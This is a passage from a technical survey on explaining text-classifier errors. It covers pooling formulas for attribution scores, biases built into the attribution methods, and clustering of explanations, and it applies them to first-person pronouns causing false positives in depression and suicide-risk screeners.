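The researchers also tested whether average reliance could be used to pick the fairest of several models. They compared seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3-4B, most of which had been treated to reduce bias. No explanation method consistently ranked the models as well as swapping the identity words in a few hundred validation comments and measuring the change. Wang and colleagues suggest that treating a model for bias also changes its attributions, which makes scores less comparable between models than within one. Lower pooled scores may therefore not mean that a new version is fairer.

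Explanations were more useful in training. The researchers added a penalty for reliance on identity words to the usual training objective:

L = L_task + α L_debias

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty consistently narrowed the gaps in false negative rates between groups, but did not always narrow the gaps in false positive rates. With one integrated gradients penalty for race, the summed gap in false negative rates fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy dropped from 79.0% to 78.0%. The summed gap in false positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen to balance that gap against accuracy. After such training, occlusion and most L2 variants could still detect reliance on identity words, but attention-based explanations became much worse at it, especially when the penalty used attention.

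### Classifiers that reason before answering

Qwen3-4B answered yes or no straight away in these tests. An analyst can score such a classifier by the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" and then apply the methods above. Wang and colleagues left out models that first reason in writing because they found that those models' predictions depended mainly on the reasoning steps rather than the original text. If the reasoning has already concluded that the writer is at risk, blanking out "I" in the post may barely change the answer, even if "I" led to that conclusion.

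One remedy is to explain the reasoning and the answer together. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, keep the model's written response fixed, mask words in the prompt, and measure how much less likely the response becomes:

ΔF = log p(response | original prompt) − log p(response | masked prompt)

Their method divides ΔF into signed scores for the masked words, using two forward runs and one backward pass through the model. They evaluated it on retrieval and reasoning tasks, not classification. A high score means the word made this particular response more likely, not necessarily that it pushed the classifier toward a flag. For example, if the reasoning quotes a word from the post, that word may score highly just because the quotation is unlikely without it.

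Other methods score the steps of the reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) does this without access to the model's internals, using a number of runs proportional to the number of steps. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's effect by regenerating the rest of the reasoning 100 times, and finds that planning and backtracking sentences tend to matter most. The steps can be connected back to the post with the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), which scores the influence of all earlier tokens, including the prompt, on each token the model writes.

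The most direct approach is to edit the post and have the model reason again. The model's answer can vary from run to run, so the analyst has to compare how often it flags each version. With 100 runs per version, chance can produce a difference of up to about 14 percentage points. Removing all first-person words from several hundred posts, with a few runs each, is a better use of the same budget than testing every word of one post.

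Asking the model whether it was biased is much less reliable. Qwen3-4B said that stereotypes or bias had influenced 86 of its 4,000 predictions. Swapping the groups changed those 86 by an average of 0.07 percentage points, compared with 2.59 points for the others.

### Biases that come from the method

An attribution method can favour certain words or positions even if the classifier has no reason to use them. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by training BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so the highest-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear in any position.

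Kamp and colleagues measured bias as the distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. On BERT, the plain gradient's position bias was between 0.39 and 0.53 across three datasets, while the other five methods, which included Partition SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, scored between 0.11 and 0.37. ModernBERT generally had less position bias but more bias toward particular tokens. On sequences of different punctuation marks, the plain gradient's token bias on ModernBERT reached 0.56.

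Some of this may come from the models, since a network can pick up accidental preferences from its starting weights or from random labels. But the methods also gave different results for the same models, so at least some of them must have added a bias of their own. The problem persisted when the task was detecting causal statements, which the models had learned to do almost perfectly. Each text contained three sentences, which the researchers arranged in every possible order. For causal texts on ModernBERT, Partition SHAP's position bias was 0.11 and LIME's was 0.01.

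Pooling makes such a bias easier to mistake for a finding. Suppose that each measured score is the sum of three parts:

measured score = true score + method bias + random noise

If the method bias is 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise hides the bias in any single text. Averaging over n texts reduces the noise to 0.5/√n but leaves the bias at 0.05. With 400 texts the bias is twice the remaining noise, and with 10,000 it is ten times as large. Using more texts therefore reduces the noise from LIME's random choice of altered copies, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty, but does not reduce a method bias toward the first word.

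Using a comparison group removes a bias in the attribution method if the bias affects both groups equally. It may not do so for personal wording, because many posts begin with "I". If false positives begin with "I" more often than the comparison texts do, a method that gives too high a score to the first position will exaggerate the difference. The analyst can check for this by comparing only occurrences of "I" in similar positions, or by explaining a copy of the classifier trained on shuffled labels. If "I" also scores highly in that copy, the original result is doubtful.

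### Using two unlike methods

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared SHAP and integrated gradients on a RoBERTa classifier trained on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments. The classifier was 94% accurate on 4,000 test comments, with 118 false positives and 120 false negatives. In false positives, SHAP tended to concentrate credit on a single trigger, such as a swear word or political term, while integrated gradients spread it over more of the comment. An analyst might therefore blame the trigger word if they used only SHAP, or the context if they used only integrated gradients.

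The study doesn't establish which account is right or how often the two differ. It describes selected cases and doesn't count how many of the 238 errors show each pattern. Its detailed examples also use different comments for each method, so some of the contrast may come from the comments. In the integrated gradients example, "to" has the third-highest score, which could be a side effect of the baseline.

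A practical rule is to pair a method that removes words, such as occlusion, with one that uses gradients, such as integrated gradients, because two methods that mask words in the same way can make the same mistakes. The analyst should pool each method's scores separately, because their scales may differ, and then compare the signs and rankings of the words. A word that both methods score as positive and rank highly in the errors is a good candidate for a counterfactual edit.

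If integrated gradients ranks first-person words highly and occlusion doesn't, the words may be substitutes for one another, which the analyst can test by removing them all at once. If the high scores belong to punctuation or words like "to", the analyst should check whether they persist with another baseline. If the two methods give a word opposite signs, its effect may depend on its neighbours, so it makes sense to score the whole phrase. Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the rest was usually also the most biased, which is a reason to distrust an outlier, though several methods can share a bias. A word that scores low on both methods may still contribute to a bias, since average LIME scores have missed a known one. Where the methods still disagree, editing the texts and rerunning the classifier gives better evidence than adding a third method and taking a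 vote.

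## Pooling the scores over many errors

After an analyst scores the words in every misclassified text, the scores form a table with one row per text and one column per word. Pooling turns each column into a single number. Most words are missing from most texts, so one word may have a large effect in a few errors while another has a small effect in nearly all of them. The pooling formula determines which ranks higher.

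### The formulas

Let φᵢⱼ be the score of word j in text i, added up over all its occurrences there, or zero if the text doesn't contain it. Let n be the number of errors and nⱼ the number that contain word j. Three formulas keep the sign of the scores:

total = φ₁ⱼ + φ₂ⱼ + … + φₙⱼ

mean over all errors = total / n

mean when present = total / nⱼ

The total and the mean over all errors always rank words in the same order, because the mean divides every word's total by the same n. The mean when present does not reflect how many errors contain the word. The same choice arises with images, where *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) calls the mean when present "relative" and the mean with zeros filled in "absolute".

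Two other formulas drop the sign:

mean absolute value = (|φ₁ⱼ| + … + |φₙⱼ|) / n

square-root rule = √(|φ₁ⱼ| + … + |φₙⱼ|)

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, describe the mean absolute value and the mean square as the two most common summaries of SHAP scores. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the square-root rule with LIME as part of an algorithm that picks a few representative texts to show a user. Taking the root doesn't change the ranking of words, since a larger sum has a larger root.

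In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (2019), or GALE, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas proposed a formula that also considers how consistently a word goes with one class. It applies the square-root rule separately to the texts that the classifier put in each class c. Calling the result I_cj, it computes each class's share and the entropy of those shares:

p_cj = I_cj / (sum of I_cj over all classes)

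Hⱼ = −Σ p_cj log p_cj, summed over the classes

The entropy Hⱼ is zero if all of the word's importance falls in one class, and highest if it is spread evenly. The final score is the square-root rule Iⱼ for all texts, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1:

class-consistency score = [1 − (Hⱼ − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)] × Iⱼ

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word.

### A thousand posts

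Suppose that the example screener processes 1,000 posts, 200 of them by people at risk. It flags 160 of those and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 harmless posts. First-person words occur in these groups as follows:

| | Posts | Posts with first-person words | Average push in those posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 80 | 72 | +0.9 |
| True positives | 160 | 144 | +0.9 |
| True negatives | 720 | 288 | +0.7 |

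The average push is lower in the true negatives because many of them contain "I" (+0.5) without "my" (+0.4). The word "hopeless" has a weight of +2.0 and occurs in four of the false positives. Pooling over the 80 false positives gives:

| | First-person words | "hopeless" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean when present | 0.90 | 2.00 |
| Mean over all errors | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Total | 64.8 | 8.0 |
| Square-root rule | 8.05 | 2.83 |

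"Hopeless" has the highest mean when present, and first-person words rank first by every other formula. First-person words are the better target for reducing false positives, because removing "hopeless" from the screener would correct at most four errors. The mean when present is still useful alongside the share of errors that contain the word. Multiplying the two gives the mean over all errors, so reporting them separately shows whether a high pooled score comes from the word's strength or its frequency.

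The pooled scores also need a comparison group. First-person words have a mean score of 0.81 over all true positives, the same as in the false positives, and 0.28 over all true negatives. Part of the gap between 0.81 and 0.28 comes from the selection effect. This effect doesn't distort the error rates, which are 20% for harmless posts with first-person words (72 of 360 flagged) and 1.8% for those without them (8 of 440).

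Even this elevenfold difference doesn't prove that the words cause the errors, since people who write about themselves may also mention sleeplessness more often. The words occur in at least 72% of the at-risk posts and 45% of the harmless ones, so some positive weight may be justified, but pooling can't determine how much.

The class-consistency score would hide the pattern. First-person words have a total importance of 194.4 in flagged posts and at least 201.6 in passed ones, an almost even split, so their weight is close to zero. The formula uses the class of the texts in which a word matters but ignores which class the word pushes them toward, so it is a poor choice for finding a word that pushes nearly every post toward a flag.

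### Why two studies ranked the formulas differently

GALE's experiments are the origin of the finding that "the choice of aggregation matters". Van der Linden and colleagues trained one classifier to sort sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp into positive and negative, and another to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They explained the classifiers' predictions on test texts with LIME and ranked all the words by the square-root rule, by the mean absolute value when present and by class consistency. Then they removed words from each test text in the order of each ranking. For up to K removals, they measured

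AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its k highest-ranked words)], summed over k = 0 to K and averaged over all texts

where f is the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. A better ranking makes this probability fall further and faster.

The square-root rule did only slightly better than removing words at random, and no better for the first few words removed. The researchers attribute this to the rule's preference for common words such as "the", which collect small scores in many texts. The other two formulas did clearly better. The mean when present was slightly ahead on the review sentences, and class consistency was ahead on the newsgroup posts.

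Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, found almost the reverse. They worked with tweets and Amazon reviews and used Anchor, a method that marks a word as an anchor if the classifier's decision nearly always stays the same when other words change. They counted how often each word was an anchor instead of adding scores. The mean when present (the share of a word's occurrences that were anchors) did worst, while the square-root rule did about as well as their own new formula.

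A difference in the tests probably explains much of the disagreement. GALE's test removed each text's own highest-ranked words, so a rare word at the top of the list affected only the texts that contained it. Mor and colleagues removed a fixed list of 20 words, which left a text unchanged if it contained none of them. Ranking by the mean when present had filled one such list with rare words like "castle", "kumar" and "lavender", so removing them could have little effect on the average text. An analyst looking for a cause shared by many errors also wants a short list that affects many texts, which is a reason to rank by the total.

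The new formula tries to avoid both rare words and uninformative common ones. At the setting used in the experiments, and before a smoothing step that keeps the order of the words, it is

score = 2 × (the word's share of all anchors) − (the word's share of all non-anchors)

A common word that is seldom an anchor loses most of its score. For one group of reviews, the square-root rule's top ten included "and", "my" and "I", which the new formula replaced with words like "wonderful" and "happy". Mor and colleagues consider such common words insignificant, and their faster version leaves out stop words (very common words such as "the") from the start. Standard stop-word lists usually include "I" and "my", so applying one before pooling will hide a bias involving personal wording.

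Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, take common words more seriously. They trained a classifier to tell which of two Swedish parties a parliamentary speech came from, and argue that a model can detect small differences in how often groups use ordinary words, which a human reader wouldn't notice. They divide each word's summed LIME scores by its number of occurrences, which puts political terms at the top and words like "as" and "one" at the bottom, and then print each top word in context. They applied the method to correct predictions but note that it can also be used on wrong ones. Reading the contexts is a good next step after any ranking, because a list of words doesn't show how people used them.

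Pooling also makes it possible to use explanations that take less computation. Running the released Anchor software on 10,000 documents took Mor and colleagues almost two days, and with better code it still took more than an hour. They then made the pooling as much as 30 times faster by trying 50 replacement words for each gap instead of 500, accepting less certainty in each explanation, and skipping words that could no longer reach the top of the list. Accepting less certainty even improved the final list in most of their tests. Random mistakes in single explanations tend to average out, so an analyst with a fixed amount of computing time may do better with rough scores for many errors than with precise scores for a few.

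### Scores that cancel out

In the example screener, a word always pushes the score in the same direction, but in most real classifiers the direction can depend on the context. Suppose a neural network gives "better" a score of +0.8 in posts like "everyone would be better off" and −0.8 in posts like "feeling better today". If the false positives contain 15 posts of each kind, the signed total for "better" is zero, although the word strongly affects 30 errors.

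The mean absolute value when present is 0.8, so it reveals the effect but not its direction. A word that scored −0.8 in all 30 posts would get the same value, even though it had pushed every one of them toward the correct decision. For sensor-like data, *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses the mean absolute value alongside a summary that takes the absolute value only after averaging:

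absolute value of the mean = |(φ₁ⱼ + … + φₙⱼ) / n|

This gives less weight to features with mixed signs. That makes sense for choosing which data to keep, but an analyst of errors may need to examine words with mixed signs.

Absolute values also make random noise look like importance. If a word has no effect but its measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, its signed mean approaches zero as the number of texts grows, while its mean absolute value in texts that contain it approaches 0.4. A common word can therefore build up a high absolute total from noise alone, which may partly explain why "the" ranks so high under the square-root rule.

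When studying false positives, it is better to add the positive and negative scores separately. "Better" would then have totals of +12 and −12, which shows that its scores need explaining. The analyst can split the 30 posts by the neighbouring words and pool the scores again within each set.

### Grouping words and texts

A bias may be spread over many words. "I", "my", "me", "myself" and "I've" could each have a modest total and rank low, although together they push most of the false positives toward a flag. The analyst can treat the sum of their scores within each text as the score of one feature, as in the thousand-post example. Other useful groups include negations, swear words, words about time and different spellings of the same word.

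Grouping also helps with rare words, since 20 words that each occur in three errors may together cover most of the errors. But the analyst should either choose the group before looking at the scores or test it on the confirmation half of the errors. Words with opposite effects also cancel out within a group, so each word's own total is worth checking.

Texts can be grouped as well. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) pooled scores separately for each dialogue act (the purpose of an utterance, such as requesting or thanking), producing a word list for each. In every setting tested, removing the words on these lists changed the detector's individual predictions more than removing the words on a single list for the whole dataset. A word that helps identify a machine-written apology may not help identify a machine-written request. Someone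 auditing a depression screener could similarly pool scores separately for posts about exams, illness and relationships, though each group would contain fewer errors.

### Clustering whole explanations

Grouping by topic requires the analyst to choose the topics. Clustering avoids this by grouping texts in which the classifier relied on similar features, and it can reveal patterns that an average hides. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from image classification. A neural network recognised ships by the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but averaging the explanations highlights only the centre of the picture.

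SpRAy scores every pixel in each image of a class, then clusters the resulting heatmaps by similarity for a person to inspect. On pictures that an older type of classifier had labelled "horse", SpRAy found four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two on a photographer's source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. Adding it to a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer to "horse".

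SpRAy also showed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures, which was usually plain blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by hand.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had much less success. They trained classifiers on images with known shortcuts and tried to use SpRAy to label which images contained the shortcut. SpRAy worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. When the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark on images of faces, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one small group, but only 20% of them belonged there. They obtained usable labels for five of the nine datasets, though some were poor. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional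 maps. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same clusters.

Delzer and Bender's test was hard. In most of the datasets, the smallest groups had only 10 of 1,000 images, and every face had the watermark, which varied only in strength. The test also required labelling each image correctly, which is harder than noticing that a shortcut exists. Some of the clusters counted as wrong may have revealed another real pattern, since SpRAy grouped faces by background colour, which Delzer and Bender suspect was also linked to the labels. Clustering only the errors might make the imbalance less severe, because texts on which a shortcut fails are more common among the errors than in the full dataset. Still, their results are a reason to treat clusters as suggestions and to try several settings before concluding that there is no pattern.

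Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, adapted clustering to text. They turned each explanation into a row with one entry per vocabulary word and set all but the five highest scores to zero. They then scaled the rows to the same magnitude, so that texts with large scores wouldn't dominate, and clustered them.

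They tried this on 2,500 film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative. In one of the five clusters, the top terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Of the reviews in this cluster, 98% contained a rating such as "3/10", which let the classifier answer without using the rest of the text. A search of the whole sample found 245 reviews with such ratings, and half of them were in this cluster.

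Explanations can also help with a single puzzling error. Ebert and colleagues took 200 comments that a toxicity classifier had misclassified and picked out 28 whose wrong label they couldn't understand from the text. For each one, they searched the training comments that carried the wrongly predicted label and found the five with the most similar explanations. These comments suggested a reason for 22 of the 28 errors. For example, the classifier had flagged "dogs pee more than they poo", and the similar comments used "pee" in insults. The researchers admit that judging which errors are puzzling and which reasons are good is subjective. Their method also ignores word order, position and length, so it can't find a bias against long texts.

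### What attribution scores add to counting words

An analyst could skip the attribution scores and count which words appear more often in misclassified texts than in correctly classified ones. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach into an algorithm called PREMISE. PREMISE looks for combinations of words that distinguish the misclassified texts, such as "how" with "many" in questions that a program answers wrongly because it can't count. It can also treat words like "color" and "colour" as alternatives.

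PREMISE judges a pattern by how much it helps to compress the data. Stating which m of N texts contain a word takes log₂ C(N, m) bits, where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m texts from N. If the word is much more common in errors, it takes fewer bits to describe the errors and the correct decisions separately:

saving = log₂ C(N, m) − log₂ C(N_error, m_error) − log₂ C(N_correct, m_correct)

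For first-person words in the 800 harmless posts, the saving is about 789 − 35 − 694 = 60 bits. PREMISE keeps a pattern if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. Two patterns that cover the same errors don't both save enough to be kept, so the list stays short.

The researchers tested PREMISE on a program that finds names in text and had been trained on one dataset but applied to another. PREMISE found 190 patterns within a few hours, while Anchor took several days and produced 4,100, many of them redundant. Some patterns revealed faults in the data, such as the words "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", which came from Bible passages where nobody had labelled the names. Retraining the program on sentences containing the top 50 patterns raised its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 0.61 to 0.67, while random sentences raised it only to 0.62. Counting can therefore help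 improve a program without attribution scores.

However, counting can't separate words that influence the classifier from words that only appear alongside them. If students often lose sleep before exams, "exams" will be common in the screener's false positives and rank high in a count. But its attribution score is −0.3, so it pushes the screener toward the correct decision on those posts. Removing its influence would produce more false positives.

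Ebert and colleagues compared the two approaches using a standard measure of how strongly each word is associated with the predicted class. Clusters built from word associations failed to isolate the film reviews with ratings; only 12% of the reviews in the best cluster had one. A digit such as "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so it is only weakly associated with either class. The gap was smaller for the toxicity classifier. Inserting one of the ten words with the highest pooled scores into a harmless comment raised the probability of "toxic" by an average of 0.41, compared with 0.31 for the ten most strongly associated words. Word associations also explained 20 of the 28 puzzling errors, almost as many as attribution scores did.

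Counting has an advantage when the classifier ignores a word that it should have used. If a complaint detector ignores "not", the word will score near zero in every error, and no pooling formula will bring it to the top. A count can still show that texts with "not" are misclassified unusually often. Counting also takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on the faithfulness of an explanation method, so it makes sense to do it first. A word that ranks high by both count and pooled score is a stronger candidate for a bias than a word that ranks high by only one.

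### How certain a pooled score is

Another set of 80 false positives would give somewhat different pooled scores, and the bootstrap estimates how different. The analyst draws 80 errors at random from the original 80, allowing repeats, recomputes the pooled score, and does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval, which in the thousand-post example runs from about 59 to 69 for the total of first-person words and from 2 to 16 for "hopeless". If some people wrote several of the posts, the analyst should draw writers instead of posts, because posts by the same person tend to be alike.

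The bootstrap can be misleading for rare words because it only resamples the texts it has. "Hopeless" scores exactly 2.0 in all four of its posts, so the interval for its mean when present has zero width. With a real classifier, the word might score very differently in a fifth post. It is safer to report the number of errors behind each pooled score and leave out words below a minimum count. Saynova and colleagues dropped words that occurred in two or fewer documents, and Mor and colleagues dropped those with fewer than five occurrences.

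These intervals treat the classifier as fixed. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out that the Shapley values of independent test cases then behave like independent draws, so ordinary statistical methods apply. Whitehouse and colleagues address the harder question of how much a feature matters for the outcome itself, regardless of the model used to predict it. For that purpose, the plain average of absolute SHAP scores includes error from the model, and an ordinary interval around it can be wrong. They derive a correction and report that no earlier method gave confidence intervals for this average. Someone studying a particular classifier's errors can use the ordinary intervals but has to recompute them after retraining.

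Testing thousands of words also produces false positives. If an analyst tests 5,000 words unrelated to the errors, about 50 will have a p-value below 0.01 by chance. Hedderich and colleagues use that threshold only as a first filter, and note that pattern mining generally lacks a suitable correction for multiple tests. For a list of single words, the simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 5,000 words, the threshold becomes 0.00001.

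Rare words can hardly pass such a test. If "hopeless" occurs in four of the 80 false positives and in none of the 720 true negatives, the probability of that split by chance is 0.00009, which is too high to pass. A fifth false positive containing the word would bring the probability just below the threshold.

Testing fewer words makes the threshold easier to reach. The analyst can use the discovery half of the errors to choose ten words or groups, then test only those on the confirmation half, with a threshold of 0.005. If "hopeless" occurred in two of the confirmation half's 40 false positives and none of its 360 true negatives, its p-value would be about 0.01, still above the threshold. First-person words, appearing in 36 of the 40 false positives and 144 of the 360 true negatives, would have a p-value far below one in a million. That would rule out chance as the explanation, but not the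 selection effect.

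## Personal wording as a cause of false positives

Real classifiers can learn to treat "I" and "my" as evidence of depression for two reasons. People with depression tend to use these words more often, which makes personal wording a real cue. Dataset builders also often take the two classes of text from different places, which makes personal wording a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being what the label means. Researchers have looked for the cue by pooling attribution scores over all predictions, by editing texts and by reading individual errors. None of the studies in this section pooled scores over false positives alone, so their evidence is less direct than the invented screener's counts.

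### How "I" becomes evidence

Labelling hundreds of thousands of posts by hand is expensive, so researchers often label each post by where it appeared. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) used 231,998 Reddit posts, labelling the half from the support forum r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and the half from r/teenagers as non-suicidal. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025), an entry in a yearly competition on detecting risk from social media, took its positives from r/depression. It found its negatives by searching all of Reddit for words like "sad" and "friendship", so that the negatives would be emotional too.

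Other datasets label people by what they have written about themselves. One Twitter dataset labels users as depressed if they have posted a phrase such as "I've been diagnosed" with depression, then gives their other tweets the same label. Someone who never mentions their own health can't be labeled depressed.

The choice of negative examples matters just as much, because a classifier that only has to separate support-forum posts from news could do well by detecting that writers are talking about themselves. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) points out that news articles and jokes are rarely written in the first person, and compares depression narratives with both other expressive stories and generic ones.

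A small calculation shows how much of a word's weight can come from the source. Suppose that "I" occurs in 90% of the at-risk training posts, 40% of the training negatives and 80% of harmless posts in which people write about their own lives. A simple classifier that treats words as independent evidence (naive Bayes) adds this amount to the log-odds when it sees "I":

ln(0.90/0.40) = ln(0.90/0.80) + ln(0.80/0.40)

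0.81 = 0.12 + 0.69

The 0.12 reflects the difference between at-risk people and other people writing about themselves, while the 0.69 reflects that between personal posts and the training negatives. The weight is about seven times too large for telling an at-risk post from a harmless diary entry.

More realistic negative examples wouldn't necessarily solve this. If 40% of harmless posts on the platform also contain "I", 0.81 is the right weight on average, because "I" helps to rule out posts about football. But that weight still raises the scores of harmless personal posts too much, and those posts will make up a large share of the false positives.

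Personal wording is partly a real cue, and psychologists have long linked it to depression. The survey *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) lists increased use of "I", "me" and "mine" among the most recognised verbal markers of depression. The usual explanation is that depression turns people's attention toward themselves.

However, the marker can be weak when both classes come from the same source. *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity* (Ren, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2023) used messages that 94 therapy clients had sent to their therapists to predict whether a client would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. A classifier that used only the frequency of first-person singular pronouns ranked a depressed client's message above a non-depressed client's only 40% of the time,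 which is worse than guessing. Using a language model's internal representation of "I" in its context raised the figure to 62%. At least in this small sample, the way people used the pronoun was more informative than its frequency.

Ren and colleagues also cite a study of healthcare workers on Reddit, who used first-person singular pronouns less at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers who ran the study interpreted this as a way of keeping a distance from traumatic events. If they are right, a screener that relies on "I" could miss some people in distress because they write about themselves less.

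### Depression and suicide-risk classifiers

The clearest pooled result comes from *A Psychologically Informed Part-of-Speech Analysis of Depression in Social Media* (Bucur, Podină and Dinu, 2021). The study used posts by 214 Reddit users who had mentioned a depression diagnosis and 1,493 other users. The dataset no longer contained those mentions. The classifier was a random forest of 50 decision trees, and its only input was how often different parts of speech appeared in each post.

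Bucur and colleagues then pooled SHAP values over 1,500 random test posts. Frequent first-person singular pronouns pushed the output toward depression, as did a lack of first-person plural ones. The strongest feature was a lack of proper nouns. The researchers see the pronoun result as confirming the psychological research, but the proper noun result suggests that the source of the posts also affected the output. Users in the comparison group wrote more about politics, with words like "trump", "government" and "vote", so a classifier could identify many of their posts by detecting political talk.

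This analysis covered all predictions, right and wrong. The classifier made many errors, with an F1 score of only 52% averaged over the two classes, but the researchers didn't pool those errors separately. The pronouns and lack of names in a harmless post about a breakup would probably both push the classifier toward predicting depression. Whether such posts made up most of the false positives is unknown.

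Another way to test the effect of personal wording is to change the pronouns. *DECK* (Novikova and Shkaruta, 2022) presents 23 behavioural tests for depression classifiers based on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Three of the tests replace "I", "me", "my", "mine" and "myself" in non-depressed texts with third-person pronouns. A model fails if it labels the edited text depressed. Under the checklist, a good model should detect heavy use of "I", and the correct label for one example, "I talk about myself and my problems a lot", is "depressed".

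The paper concludes that the models rely on first-person pronouns. Its main evidence is that models with higher ordinary accuracy also passed more of the pronoun tests (a correlation of 0.72). But a model that ignored pronouns would show the same correlation, because it would give the same answer before and after the swap. The useful comparison is between the original and edited versions of the same texts. Novikova and Shkaruta don't report it, but their accuracy, F1 scores and pass rates imply the following numbers for the Twitter dataset of self-reported diagnoses, which had 1,173 non-depressed test tweets:

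| False positives | Original tweets | "I" to "they" | "I" to "he" | "I" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 389 | 362 | 355 | 350 |
| ALBERT | 467 | 467 | 453 | 445 |

The swaps reduced RoBERTa's false positives by 7–10% and ALBERT's by at most 5%. The opposite swap, from third person to first person in depressed tweets, raised RoBERTa's correct flags from 1,120 to 1,121 and left ALBERT's at 1,063. These are net changes, and the swaps could not affect tweets without the relevant pronouns, so the effect on the others may be larger. Still, the results are weak evidence that pronouns drive these models' decisions, and most of the false positives must have other causes. Other personal wording may cause some of them, since "they cried all day" still describes someone's feelings.

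The effect may have been small because the researchers had removed companies, bots and other non-personal accounts, so both classes consisted of tweets by individual people. Pronouns mattered more on eRisk, where many of the comparison posts were about politics. Counting pronouns was useless among therapy clients, who were all writing about themselves. The three studies differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the negative examples caused these differences, but that explanation fits all three results.

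*Beyond Accuracy: Interpreting Topic Representation in Suicide Ideation Detection Models* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) raises the similar concern that suicide-risk classifiers may learn to treat relationship problems, anxiety and hopelessness as sufficient signs of suicidality, because these topics are so common in the suicidal class. The paper's main dataset comes mostly from r/SuicideWatch and other mental health forums. Ghanadian et al. trained one ALBERT classifier on this dataset and another on a mixture of real posts and synthetic ones covering a wider range of topics.

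The study examined the models' internal features instead of their errors. For each topic, it measured the distance between the average features of posts on that topic and those of unrelated Reddit posts:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The distance is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. With the added data, it rose from 0.18 to 0.51 for relationship problems and from 0.02 to 0.20 for immigration. Ghanadian and colleagues describe this as a clearer representation of the topics, but acknowledge that it doesn't establish what causes the predictions. The increase is also little evidence about false positives, because the comparison had no separate set of harmless posts on the same topics, and a model that flagged every post about a breakup could also produce a large distance.

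*Before the Labels* (2026) reports that in clinical notes, 27.8% of the passages labelled as present suicidal thoughts contained a marker of past time. It suggests that a classifier trained on these passages might flag patients for thoughts they no longer have, but doesn't test this. If the same is true of social media, people who write about their recovery would be at particular risk of a false flag.

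### Errors that a stronger pronoun cue might prevent

Other studies have found nearly the opposite problem. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) used a language model to identify posts whose writers described their own mental health problems, then had people check the model's labels. The false positives came mainly from awareness campaigns, advocacy, metaphor, humour and discussion of other people. Clinicians reviewing the system in *DepressionAgent* (2026), which assesses speech and video as well as text, found that it sometimes treated a description of someone else's depression as the participant's own.

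Both findings come from reading misclassified posts, without using attribution scores. They limit what an analyst should do about a high pooled score for "I". If the label means that the writer is in distress, the classifier has to distinguish "I am depressed" from "depression is common". Making it ignore pronouns could reduce false positives among diary-like posts but increase them among awareness posts.

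A better model would also use the rest of the sentence. The clinicians found that *DepressionAgent* had interpreted poor sleep caused by uncomfortable bedding as persistent sleep disturbance. The participant was describing a real symptom of their own, so a classifier could make this mistake whatever weight it gave to "I".

Some apparent mistakes on personal accounts may also be disagreements about the label. In *DepressLLM* (2025), two psychiatrists reviewed 16 confident predictions that contradicted the writers' questionnaire scores. Both agreed with the model's prediction in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other about the other four. They knew what the model had predicted, which may have influenced them. Still, a person can write a bleak account of a bad year and report few current symptoms. An analyst who pools such errors may therefore find words that a psychiatrist would also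 consider worrying.

In monitored schools, a false positive can lead to an unwanted intervention in a student's life. Students who write openly about their lives include more personal details that a screener could wrongly flag, and they may stop writing about their feelings if they learn that doing so brings an official response.

### Accounts of harassment and illness
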